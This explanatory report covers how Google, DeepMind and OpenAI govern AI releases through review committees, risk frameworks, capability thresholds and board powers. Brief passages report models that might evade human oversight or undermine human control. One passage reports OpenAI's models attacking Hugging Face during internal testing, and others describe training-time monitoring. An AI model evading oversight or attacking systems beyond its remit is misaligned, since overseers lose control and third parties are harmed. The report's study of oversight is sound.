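# Internal review committees at AI developers: how they judge research and products against published principles

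## What an internal review committee is and which principles it applies

An internal review committee is a standing group inside a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI). It examines projects before they go ahead and approves them, refuses them, attaches conditions or gives advice. Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. Drug researchers want it, but its predictions might also help someone make a toxin more potent. The laboratory can let anyone download the model, run it behind a website that screens requests, share it with a few universities, or keep it in house. The team that built it would like to publish, but someone has to decide and give reasons beyond the team's enthusiasm.

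Google faced a similar choice with AlphaFold 3, its own model of this type. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) includes a case study on the risks the company examined in order to deploy it.

### Four kinds of committee

Research review covers a project, dataset, paper or collaboration, before or during the work. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes one case. Researchers asked for a review of a dataset they had built from Wikipedia biographies to test whether translation software gets people's gender right. The reviewers looked at why the team had chosen that source and how it had balanced men and women, then recommended that the team publish a data card, a structured description of how it had made and tested the dataset. At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, the Responsibility and Safety Council does this kind of review.

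Launch review happens just before a model or product is released. At Google, executives with expertise in responsible AI examine test results, safeguards and risks before deciding whether to launch. The requirements depend on the product. For instance, an application that generates audiovisual content must include a reliable way to trace the content's origin, such as Google's SynthID.

A frontier-risk advisory group has the narrower job of assessing whether a company's most capable models could help cause very large harms, such as a biological attack, and whether the safeguards are good enough. One example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations but leaves the decisions to someone else.

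A board committee consists of company directors. Management answers to the board, so directors can question a launch that the chief executive wants. But they depend on management for most of what they know about the launch.

All four groups could review the protein model. Research reviewers might ask early on whether the training data should include viruses that infect people. The advisory group would ask how much the finished model helps a would-be attacker, and launch reviewers would decide whether to offer it as a download or through the screened website. The directors would probably hear of it only if the others disagreed or the stakes were unusually high. When a company says it "reviewed" a model, readers therefore need to know which review took place. A launch review comes too late to change most decisions about a project's data, models and methods of evaluation. Bernstein, Rajala and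 colleagues (2021) argue in *ESR* that ethical questions belong at the start of a project, before researchers have made those decisions.

### Why university ethics boards do not do this work

Universities and hospitals already have committees that can stop research. In the United States these are called institutional review boards (IRBs), and their principles go back to the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation that governs IRBs, sending the protein model to one would be mostly pointless.

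The current text is in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, part of the US government's online code of regulations. It covers research on human subjects that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so a company that pays for its own research is often outside it. A human subject is a living individual from whom a researcher obtains information through interaction or intervention, or whose identifiable private information the researcher handles. Training a model on protein structures therefore involves no human subjects. The rule also exempts secondary research on identifiable private information that is publicly available, so training a model on public text about millions of real people may be exempt.

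Even when a project does reach a board, one clause in the regulation excludes the main worry about the protein model from the board's review. When weighing risks, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. A toxin that a stranger designs two years later with a published model seems to be another such effect.

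Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford University report that institutional review boards (IRBs) such as Stanford's do not treat a study as human subjects research if it studies an algorithm rather than human behaviour. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) likewise distinguishes direct effects on participants from later uses of a result. It also notes that ethics boards are becoming more common in computer science because more AI research now involves human participants or their data. A company that tests a medical chatbot on patients may well need an IRB, which would examine the risk to those patients but not the chatbot's wider effects.

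SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on research ethics, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards also try to minimise risks to living people who are exposed to research without being its subjects. This would cover bystanders but not obviously society at large, and the clause excluding long-range effects was still in the regulation in June 2026. There is a similar gap for environmental harm. Many university policies mention it, but *Pushing the Limits* (2026) finds that they do not specify how much harm should trigger a review, so computing research that raises no other concerns is not reviewed for its environmental effects.

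IRBs are still worth studying for anyone designing a company committee, because the Common Rule is specific about matters that companies often leave vague. A board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest must stay out of the review, except to supply information. The board can approve a project, require changes or refuse it, and it can later suspend an approval. If it refuses a project, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. Its minutes must record the votes and the reasons for any refusal or required change. Officials of the institution may block research that the board has approved, but they may not authorize research without the board's approval.

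A company that sets up an AI review committee decides each of these points itself, unless another law applies. It can leave out the outside member, keep sparse minutes and let a senior executive overrule the group. But the committee can also consider anything, including the long-range effects that an IRB must ignore.

Some institutions set up ethics reviews before most AI companies had published any principles. Microsoft Research started a programme in 2013 that considers effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals. Bernstein and colleagues used it as a model for the Ethics and Society Review at Stanford, a faculty panel that examined 41 proposals in its first year. No regulation backed the panel, but a large AI funding programme withheld grants until researchers had completed the review. The funding programme kept the final decision. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that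 a company could similarly make review a condition of something scarce, such as the right to hire staff or interns.

### Principles, risk frameworks and law

Committees judge projects against AI principles, risk frameworks, and laws such as the Common Rule. AI principles are a short public statement of what a company wants its AI to do and what it will not build. Google has called its own an "ethical charter". A risk framework is longer and more technical, and sets out which safeguards each level of dangerous capability requires and who decides. Google's Frontier Safety Framework dates from 2024. A February 2025 update added recommendations on where to guard most tightly against model theft, a procedure to prevent misuse of deployed systems, and an approach to the risk that an autonomous system might deliberately undermine human control.

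A reviewer applies each of these texts differently. Under a principle, the reviewer judges whether the protein model's likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks, and two careful people can disagree about that. A framework turns part of that judgment into a test. If the model reaches a stated level of capability, certain safeguards must be in place before release. This is easier to check, although someone still has to choose the level and design the test. When a law applies, the committee's own view of the merits matters much less, because the committee cannot waive a legal duty.

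They also differ in who can change them. A company can rewrite its principles or its framework whenever it likes. Google says its principles guide its decisions and inform its frameworks and policies, so a change to the principles can affect those too. Google made a large change to its principles in 2025.

### Google's principles of 2018

Google's original principles came out of a dispute about military work. Google had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon under Project Maven. Kelleher (2018) reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the following month. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* gives the number of signatures as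 more than 4,000. Google then said that it would not renew the contract and, SecurityWeek reported, published its principles about a week later. No outside body was reviewing such work because of the gap left by university boards, but the protest better explains why Google wrote down its rules when it did.

Google's AI principles, published on 7 June 2018, set seven objectives. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy design principles, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be made available for uses that accord with these principles. Under the last objective, Google listed four factors it would consider when a technology has several uses: the technology's primary purpose and how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use, whether it is unique or generally available,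 the scale of its impact, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or building something custom.

Google also named four areas in which it would not design or deploy AI:

1. Technologies that do harm overall, or probably would. If a project carried a material risk, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it, and with safety constraints.
2. Weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
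3. Surveillance technologies that collect or use information in ways that break internationally accepted norms.
4. Technologies built for ends that conflict with human rights or with widely accepted principles of international law.

Some of this was less concrete than Google's description of it as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The first area is a balancing test placed in a list of prohibitions, and the third depends on norms that Google did not identify. The weapons clause was the firmest part, but it still depended heavily on the words "principal purpose". The list did not end military work, and Google said in the same post that it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

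### The rewrite of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its seven objectives and four excluded areas with three principles, each explained in a few bullet points: bold innovation; responsible development and deployment; and "collaborative progress, together". The new text, Google's *AI Principles*, has no list of things the company will not build and does not mention weapons or surveillance.

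Google kept other parts in a changed form. The balancing test is almost the same and is now the first bullet under bold innovation. It says Google will develop and deploy AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Google used to rule out any technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Now it says "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" should help align AI with user goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. Google dropped its 2018 commitment to give people relevant explanations and a chance to appeal, as well as the one on notice and consent for the use of data. The principles still cover unfair bias, testing, privacy and security, and they now include respect for intellectual property.

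Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the change, gives several reasons for it. AI had grown since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democratic countries had published their own frameworks, so companies could now look to common standards. Google also cited global competition for leadership in AI in a complex geopolitical landscape. It wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

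The post does not mention the excluded areas, so it gives no direct argument for dropping them. Its reasons about competition and national security come closest to one. The appeal to common standards is weaker, because the framework Google says it follows, from the US standards agency NIST, covers how to govern, map, measure and manage risk, and a company can follow every step of it and still build a weapon. Google did add that it would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would take into account whether work needs custom research or relies on widely available technology. Both ideas come from the 2018 text, but the new one presents them as things to consider.

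Criticism from inside Google grew after the company announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left in June over the company's defence contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October. She objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, and said she did not want to help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher who fought the Pentagon deal from within, raised the objection most relevant to review. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner argues that powerful people and institutions broke their promises on AI ethics under pressure, and reports that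 Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, insisted that the principles "haven't changed".

The two documents contradict Hassabis if he meant the 2018 principles, but he seems to be right if he meant the 2025 ones. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, still showed the "bold innovation" wording in October 2026, and Google says its 2026 progress report describes how it applies the principles to products and research.

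It is less clear whether the old list would have stopped the Pentagon contract. Google had left military work open in 2018, and a general-purpose model has no single principal purpose. The contract is classified, so outsiders cannot compare its terms with either text. The change more clearly affects reviewers. Before February 2025, a reviewer who believed a project amounted to a weapon could cite a sentence in the principles and ask for a refusal. Now the reviewer has to show that the risks outweigh the benefits, to executives whose company has named support for national security as one of its goals.

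## The review bodies at Google and Google DeepMind

Google divides its AI reviews among several groups. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, runs some of these groups. Others serve the whole company or advise the board of its parent, Alphabet. The groups have similar names, and Google describes them in separate documents that do not always cover the same groups.

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) says that DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) has a longer public record, but DeepMind describes its role as mostly advisory.

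### The Institutional Review Committee

In 2022 DeepMind's main review group was the Institutional Review Committee (IRC). It considered how DeepMind's technology might affect the world, so despite its name, it was not the kind of ethics board that universities have.

According to *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), the committee met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy professionals. *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (TNW, 2023), based on an interview with chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, lists almost the same professions.

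The committee's members looked for ways to spread the benefits of a technology more widely. They also suggested changing or slowing some research or applications, and identified projects that needed outside advice. They "endorsed" DeepMind's planned set of AlphaFold releases. A committee that only advises could have done all of this, but so could one that had the power to refuse projects and rarely used it. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not explain what happened when a team disagreed with the committee.

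DeepMind had its own rules at the time, called the Operating Principles, which named areas of research and applications that the laboratory would not pursue. TNW mentions autonomous weapons as one example. The principles were written for a research company and were meant to be consistent with Google's.

### The Responsibility and Safety Council

By October 2023 DeepMind was writing about the RSC instead of the IRC. The British government had asked AI companies about their safety practices before a summit that autumn, and Google DeepMind (2023) replied that the RSC had held regular review meetings for more than five years. That would date the RSC to 2018 or earlier, well before the 2022 post about the IRC, so the two are probably the same committee under different names.

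However, DeepMind emphasised the members' disciplines in 2022 and their rank in 2023, when it described the RSC as a rotating set of senior leaders chosen to represent different teams and functions. Senior leaders can more easily get a recommendation carried out, but some of them are also likely to run the teams whose projects come up for review. DeepMind's description of the council includes no conflict-of-interest rule like the one that binds a university board.

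The 2023 reply also gives the fullest account of how a model reached the council. The Responsible Development and Innovation team first worked out whether a proposed model or update might pose ethical or safety risks. If so, the team and the model's developers wrote a standardised Ethics and Safety Assessment. This set out the model's risks and benefits, how they might arise in practice, and how the developers planned to address the risks. The team and developers revised the assessment as work on the model continued. For many models, they drew on dedicated research or consulted outside experts.

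Leading models also went through tests. In 2023 the existing tests for language models covered content safety, fairness and inclusion, and DeepMind was developing others for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks.

The RSC used the assessment and the test results to recommend whether DeepMind should continue developing a model or deploy it, and on what conditions. It could also prompt teams to invent new safeguards. DeepMind gives the example of SynthID, its watermarking tool.

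This procedure lets the council intervene early, but the council learns about a project largely from a document that the project's own developers helped write. Its members need either time to question that document or someone on the staff who will question it for them.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety* described the RSC more briefly, as a "longstanding internal review group" that evaluates the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations against the AI principles. The council's other role is "advising and partnering with research and product teams on our highest impact work". The page listed Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, as co-chairs.

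This remit is wide enough that a joint project with a university could come before the council even if it never led to a product. Google also says it worked with the RSC, among others, on the safety of Gemini Robotics, its models for controlling robots. However, DeepMind now describes the council's power in weaker terms than in 2023. A council that recommends whether a project should proceed can recommend stopping it, while a partner in the project normally wants it to succeed. DeepMind may only have shortened the text, and nothing in the new version rules out a recommendation to stop.

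The RSC now judges projects against the AI principles, so Google's February 2025 rewrite of those principles directly affects its reviews. DeepMind does not mention its separate Operating Principles in this description. If the old Operating Principles no longer apply, a council member who objects to a weapons project can no longer cite either DeepMind's list of excluded areas or Google's.

It is unclear whether Ibrahim and King still chair the council, because Google has reorganised DeepMind since March. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was giving up the title of chief executive to become chairman, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer and lead author of the 2022 post about the IRC, was taking over daily operations. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led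 to the unraveling* that Kavukcuoglu answers directly to Pichai and did not become DeepMind's chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence, but a Google spokesperson said it would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

Google also planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Either change could affect who sits on the RSC, because its members are DeepMind's senior leaders and one of its chairs was in charge of responsibility, though what it reviews may stay the same.

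### Two councils for artificial general intelligence

Google has two other councils with "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in their names. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and is its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. Google DeepMind says on its web page that the council works closely with the RSC to protect the laboratory's processes, systems and research against extreme risks from powerful future AI. The page does not list the council's other members or say whether it can stop any work. In February 2025 DeepMind gave the council the specific task of periodically checking how the laboratory was carrying out its Frontier Safety Framework.

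The members of the AGI Futures Council come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board of directors. The council advises management and the board on the long-term opportunities, risks and effects of AGI. Its topics include safety and security priorities, scientific "moonshots", ways to spread the benefits of AI, and national and international standards.

The AGI Futures Council includes both board directors and managers. Google says it complements the groups that review launches, and it has no stated power over a particular model. If DeepMind's researchers disagreed about releasing a model, the council could discuss what the dispute meant for Google's long-term plans, but Google does not describe the council as the place to settle it.

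### Reviews across Google

DeepMind's committees cover only part of Google's work with AI. In 2023 Google also had a central team that reviewed the ethics of new AI and other advanced technologies before launch. The team consulted Google specialists in fairness, security, privacy, human rights and the social sciences. It also asked Google's employee resource groups, which are staff networks, about cultural context. In its reply to the British government, Google DeepMind mentions the team as one way Google put its principles into practice, but does not say whether the team could block a launch.

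The Responsible AI Council, a group of senior executives, sat above it or perhaps beside it and assessed new and high-risk questions about developing and deploying models. At the same time, Google was moving checks on new models into its existing procedures for trust and safety and for enterprise risk, the company's general system for managing threats to its business. This probably made AI review harder for product teams to avoid, since they had to follow those procedures anyway. It also makes it harder for outsiders to identify one group responsible for applying the principles.

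By February 2026 Google was describing a different arrangement. Google says in its progress report that expert reviews, guided by the AI principles, check AI launches against its standards for responsibility. DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews and approves models. Applications, meaning products and features built on a model, go through Google's launch infrastructure and "centralized expert risk reviews", as well as several forums for particular kinds of application.

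This separation makes sense because the same model can be safe in one product and risky in another. For example, Google has added features to Chrome that let Gemini carry out tasks on websites. Approving the Gemini model does not settle whether the browser should be able to make purchases or post on social media for its user, and a reviewer who saw only the model's test results would have little reason to consider the question. Google required the agent to get the user's confirmation before buying or posting anything.

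The central ethics team and the Responsible AI Council do not appear in Google's 2026 account of its governance groups. The centralised risk reviews may be the ethics team's work under another name, or Google may have divided that work among other groups.

In the same account, Google lists the Launch Review forum, the forums for applications and the AGI Futures Council, but not the RSC, the DeepMind council that reviews projects against the principles the report is about. DeepMind's website still listed the RSC a month later, so the omission is not good evidence that Google had closed it. Google may have left it out because it was describing only launches and long-term strategy, and thought of the RSC as part of research.

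### Who decides under the Frontier Safety Framework

The most consequential decisions should fall under Google DeepMind's risk framework, the *Frontier Safety Framework*. In July, the framework's web page listed version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, as the latest.

The framework depends on critical capability levels, the points at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For biological and similar weapons, a model reaches the level when its help to people with low to medium resources would add expected harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 also has lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

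Suppose a new Gemini model does unexpectedly well on biology tests. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the decision would go roughly as follows:

1. Before the model's first release outside the company, DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations". It compares the results with an alert threshold, which should give warning that the model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.
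2. If the model crosses the alert threshold, DeepMind works out how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, with help from internal and external experts as needed. If the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.
3. If the model has reached the critical level, DeepMind adds safeguards and assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. It must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risks far enough.
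4. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. DeepMind releases the model only if the answer is yes.
5. If later evidence leads to a material change in the safety case, the case goes back to the same function for review.

The fourth step amounts to a veto over release, the clearest power to refuse in any of these documents. But the framework's short governance section does not name the body that holds this veto. DeepMind says there that it has clearly defined responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", legal, compliance and safety reviews, and procedures for escalating problems. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, calls this section "thin".

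Google DeepMind (2025) was more specific in version 2.0, from February 2025. It wrote that when a model reached an alert threshold, appropriate governance bodies would review and approve the response plan, and it gave as examples the AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. This is the best evidence that the RSC has at some point been able to approve something as well as advise on it. The evidence is loose, because DeepMind introduced the list with "such as" and could have used any one of the three bodies, or another one.

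Even then, DeepMind did not name the body that would make the final decision on release. In a post announcing version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said that general release would require the "appropriate corporate governance body" to review and approve the safety case. The named councils were examples of bodies that might approve an earlier step, the plan for dealing with a dangerous capability.

The decision now covers more cases. In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, it applied to making a model generally available. Version 3.0, from September 2025, extended it to external deployments and, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, to large-scale internal use. Version 3.1 changed "large scale" to "high-risk" and extended the internal-use rule to models that might be able to evade human oversight.

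The biology model in the example would not need this approval for internal use. DeepMind believes background checks, access restrictions and similar controls deal well enough with the risk of its own staff misusing such a model.

For low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, DeepMind may skip the full capability assessment if the governance function accepts the remaining risk. The unnamed function therefore both applies the rule and grants exemptions from it. DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", so it matters more who does the analysis.

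### The bodies compared

The table gives the powers that Google and DeepMind have described in public. Internal charters may say more.

| Body | Members | What it reviews | Stated power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional Review Committee | Rotating experts from several disciplines | DeepMind projects, papers and collaborations | Suggests changes; endorsed the AlphaFold releases | Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2022 |
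| Responsibility and Safety Council | Rotating senior leaders; Ibrahim and King were co-chairs in March 2026 | DeepMind research, projects and collaborations | Recommends whether to proceed and on what conditions; advises teams | Google DeepMind, 2023; Google DeepMind, 2026 |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Legg; other members not given | Extreme risks from future AGI | Works with the RSC; a possible approver of response plans in 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2026; Google DeepMind, 2025 |
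| Google's central ethics review team | Dedicated staff, with advice from internal experts | New AI and advanced technologies before launch | Not given | Google DeepMind, 2023 |
| Responsible AI Council | Includes senior executives | New and high-risk questions about models | Assesses them | Google DeepMind, 2023 |
| Google Trust & Compliance Council | Not given | Response plans under the framework | A possible approver in 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
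| Launch Review forum | Not given | Model launches | Approves releases | Google, 2026 |
| AGI Futures Council | Google senior managers and Alphabet directors | Long-term effects of AGI | Makes recommendations to the board and management | Google, 2026 |
| "Appropriate governance function" | Not given | Residual risk of models that reach a capability level | Must accept the risk before release | Google DeepMind, 2026 |

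### What the documents leave unclear

The biggest gap is how the RSC relates to the Launch Review forum. In 2023 the RSC made recommendations about deploying models, and as of 2026 the forum approves their release. The simplest reading is that the RSC advises a team while it develops a model and the forum then decides whether to release it. The forum may instead have taken over the RSC's work on releases, leaving the council with research and partnerships. Google does not say whether the forum receives the RSC's advice or must give reasons for rejecting it.

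If the RSC's objections go to the forum in writing, the people approving a release have to deal with them, but if the advice goes only to the project team, the forum might approve a model without learning that anyone had objected. Google has not said who sits on the forum. If its members are the same senior leaders who sit on the RSC, it would hardly provide a second opinion.

The forum may also be the "appropriate governance function" in the Frontier Safety Framework, since both have to agree before DeepMind releases a model. Alternatively, a separate body may judge the severe risks first and leave everything else to the forum. It is also unclear which body receives outside testers' findings. Google (2025) told the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, that it periodically reports the results of external evaluations to "governance groups", but did not name them in that answer.

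An outsider can learn little from this about a real decision, such as the one to release Gemini 3. In its 2026 progress report, Google describes the model's safety tests, names several outside evaluators and refers to a separate report on why "we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". Google does not say in the progress report which of its groups "we" refers to, or whether the RSC was consulted.

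## The review bodies at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta

OpenAI is clearer than Google about who decides. Its chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision on releasing a model. Anthropic has also named its decision-makers, while Microsoft and Meta have given only the rank of theirs. Once the decision-maker is known, it is more useful to ask who picks that person's advisers and who can reverse the decision.

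### OpenAI: from test results to the chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas of ability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

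Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Before release, staff run automated tests on it. OpenAI has chosen in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Staff write a Capabilities Report with the results and anything that might make those results misleading, then send the report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the High threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which means slower work such as attacks by human experts or an evaluation by an outside organisation. The group is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including how good the tests were, and not decide on the scores alone.

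If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways someone could use this release to cause severe harm and matches each one to a safeguard. It also covers how well the safeguards work, the residual risk and the limits of the evidence. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a different kind of release.

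None of these options is a plain refusal. When the SAG objects, it is expected to propose what OpenAI should do instead, and to keep its proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Teams probably find this more useful than a refusal, but it requires the advisers to find a version of the release they can accept, which could be hard if nobody yet knows how to make the model safe.

The recommendation and its reasons go to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person accepts any residual risk and decides whether to proceed.

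### How independent the advisers are

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. Under Appendix B, OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the other members cannot outvote the chair.

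Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster". The rule sensibly prevents advisers from vetoing a release by delaying it indefinitely. But a chief executive who expected an unwelcome recommendation could also use it to decide before receiving one. University officials cannot bypass an ethics board in this way.

The SAG has more control over the steps before the release decision. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a given ability could lead to severe harm. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. If the SAG decides that a model is covered, the model has to go through the tests and reports, so the evidence is on file if a chief executive then releases it against the SAG's advice.

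OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead with major releases. If leadership rejects the SAG's advice, Appendix B does not require it to notify the board.

### The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026

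On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said then that the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The new document does not change who decides on release, and refers readers to Appendix B for details. It adds a second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's most capable models in the EU and whose directors oversee systemic risk there. OpenAI does not explain what those directors could do about a model that its chief executive had already approved.

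The two frameworks also set different thresholds for harm. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A risk could therefore fall well short of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework, and reviewers would still have to address it under the newer one.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate structure, calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. It complains, among other things, that the SAG is no longer explicitly responsible for threat models, threshold findings and the adequacy of safeguards. The difference matters because OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the new framework.

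This changes little for the release decision, since Appendix B already let leadership act without the SAG. The complaint is stronger for the earlier findings, where the SAG had real authority. OpenAI could answer that the newer framework includes the SAG's role by referring to Appendix B, but it cites the appendix only for "additional detail", which is a weak basis for a legal duty.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August

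OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described two events that had changed the company's view of the risks. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing, and early evidence suggested that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would rewrite the Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

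The new version had not appeared by September, when Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025. OpenAI was still applying the old thresholds on 1 September. *Path to Astra* designated Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level.

That designation exposed a gap in the old text. The framework's strictest rule requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI had no such standard and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain points out that Astra reached that level before OpenAI had updated the framework, and argues that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards. OpenAI did pause some training, and it restarted its largest run on 28 August.

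OpenAI was always going to decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough to end the halt. A standard written in advance would at least have let the SAG or the board compare the safeguards with something besides the company's view at the time.

Some of the August changes are stricter than anything in Appendix B. OpenAI now runs automated monitoring on its most capable models during training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI immediately halts the process that triggered it. Appendix B, by contrast, allows leadership to go ahead while the SAG is still unsure. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

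OpenAI may also move formal review to an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this requirement. If it becomes a rule, someone will have to sign off on training runs as well as releases.

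It has also become less clear who prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company's spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks. This probably makes the SAG more important, as one of the few places where someone would look at all of a model's risks together.

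### Whether OpenAI's board committee can halt a release

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the committee gained the authority to delay launches until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns (Fortune, 2024).

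The Preparedness Framework gives the SSC a more modest role. Under Appendix B, the SSC has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from leadership, but the power to reverse decisions belongs to the board.

The strongest statement of the Safety and Security Committee's (SSC) powers dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the change and obtained conditions. Under the Delaware terms, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, the SSC can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The SSC could therefore stop the release of a model that had passed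 every test in the Preparedness Framework and won the support of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the chief executive.

The SSC also stayed outside the new company, as a committee of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company's directors may consider only its mission in safety and security matters, including those that involve the SSC's decisions. So they could not properly oppose a halt on the grounds that it would cost shareholders money.

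Kolter has described the power more mildly. He told Fortune (2025) that the committee could "request delays of model releases" until certain safeguards were in place, but declined to say whether it had ever done so. Not For Private Gain quotes his later testimony in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, where he said that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice and its requests for more data had held up other models "many other times". He added that nobody had pushed back.

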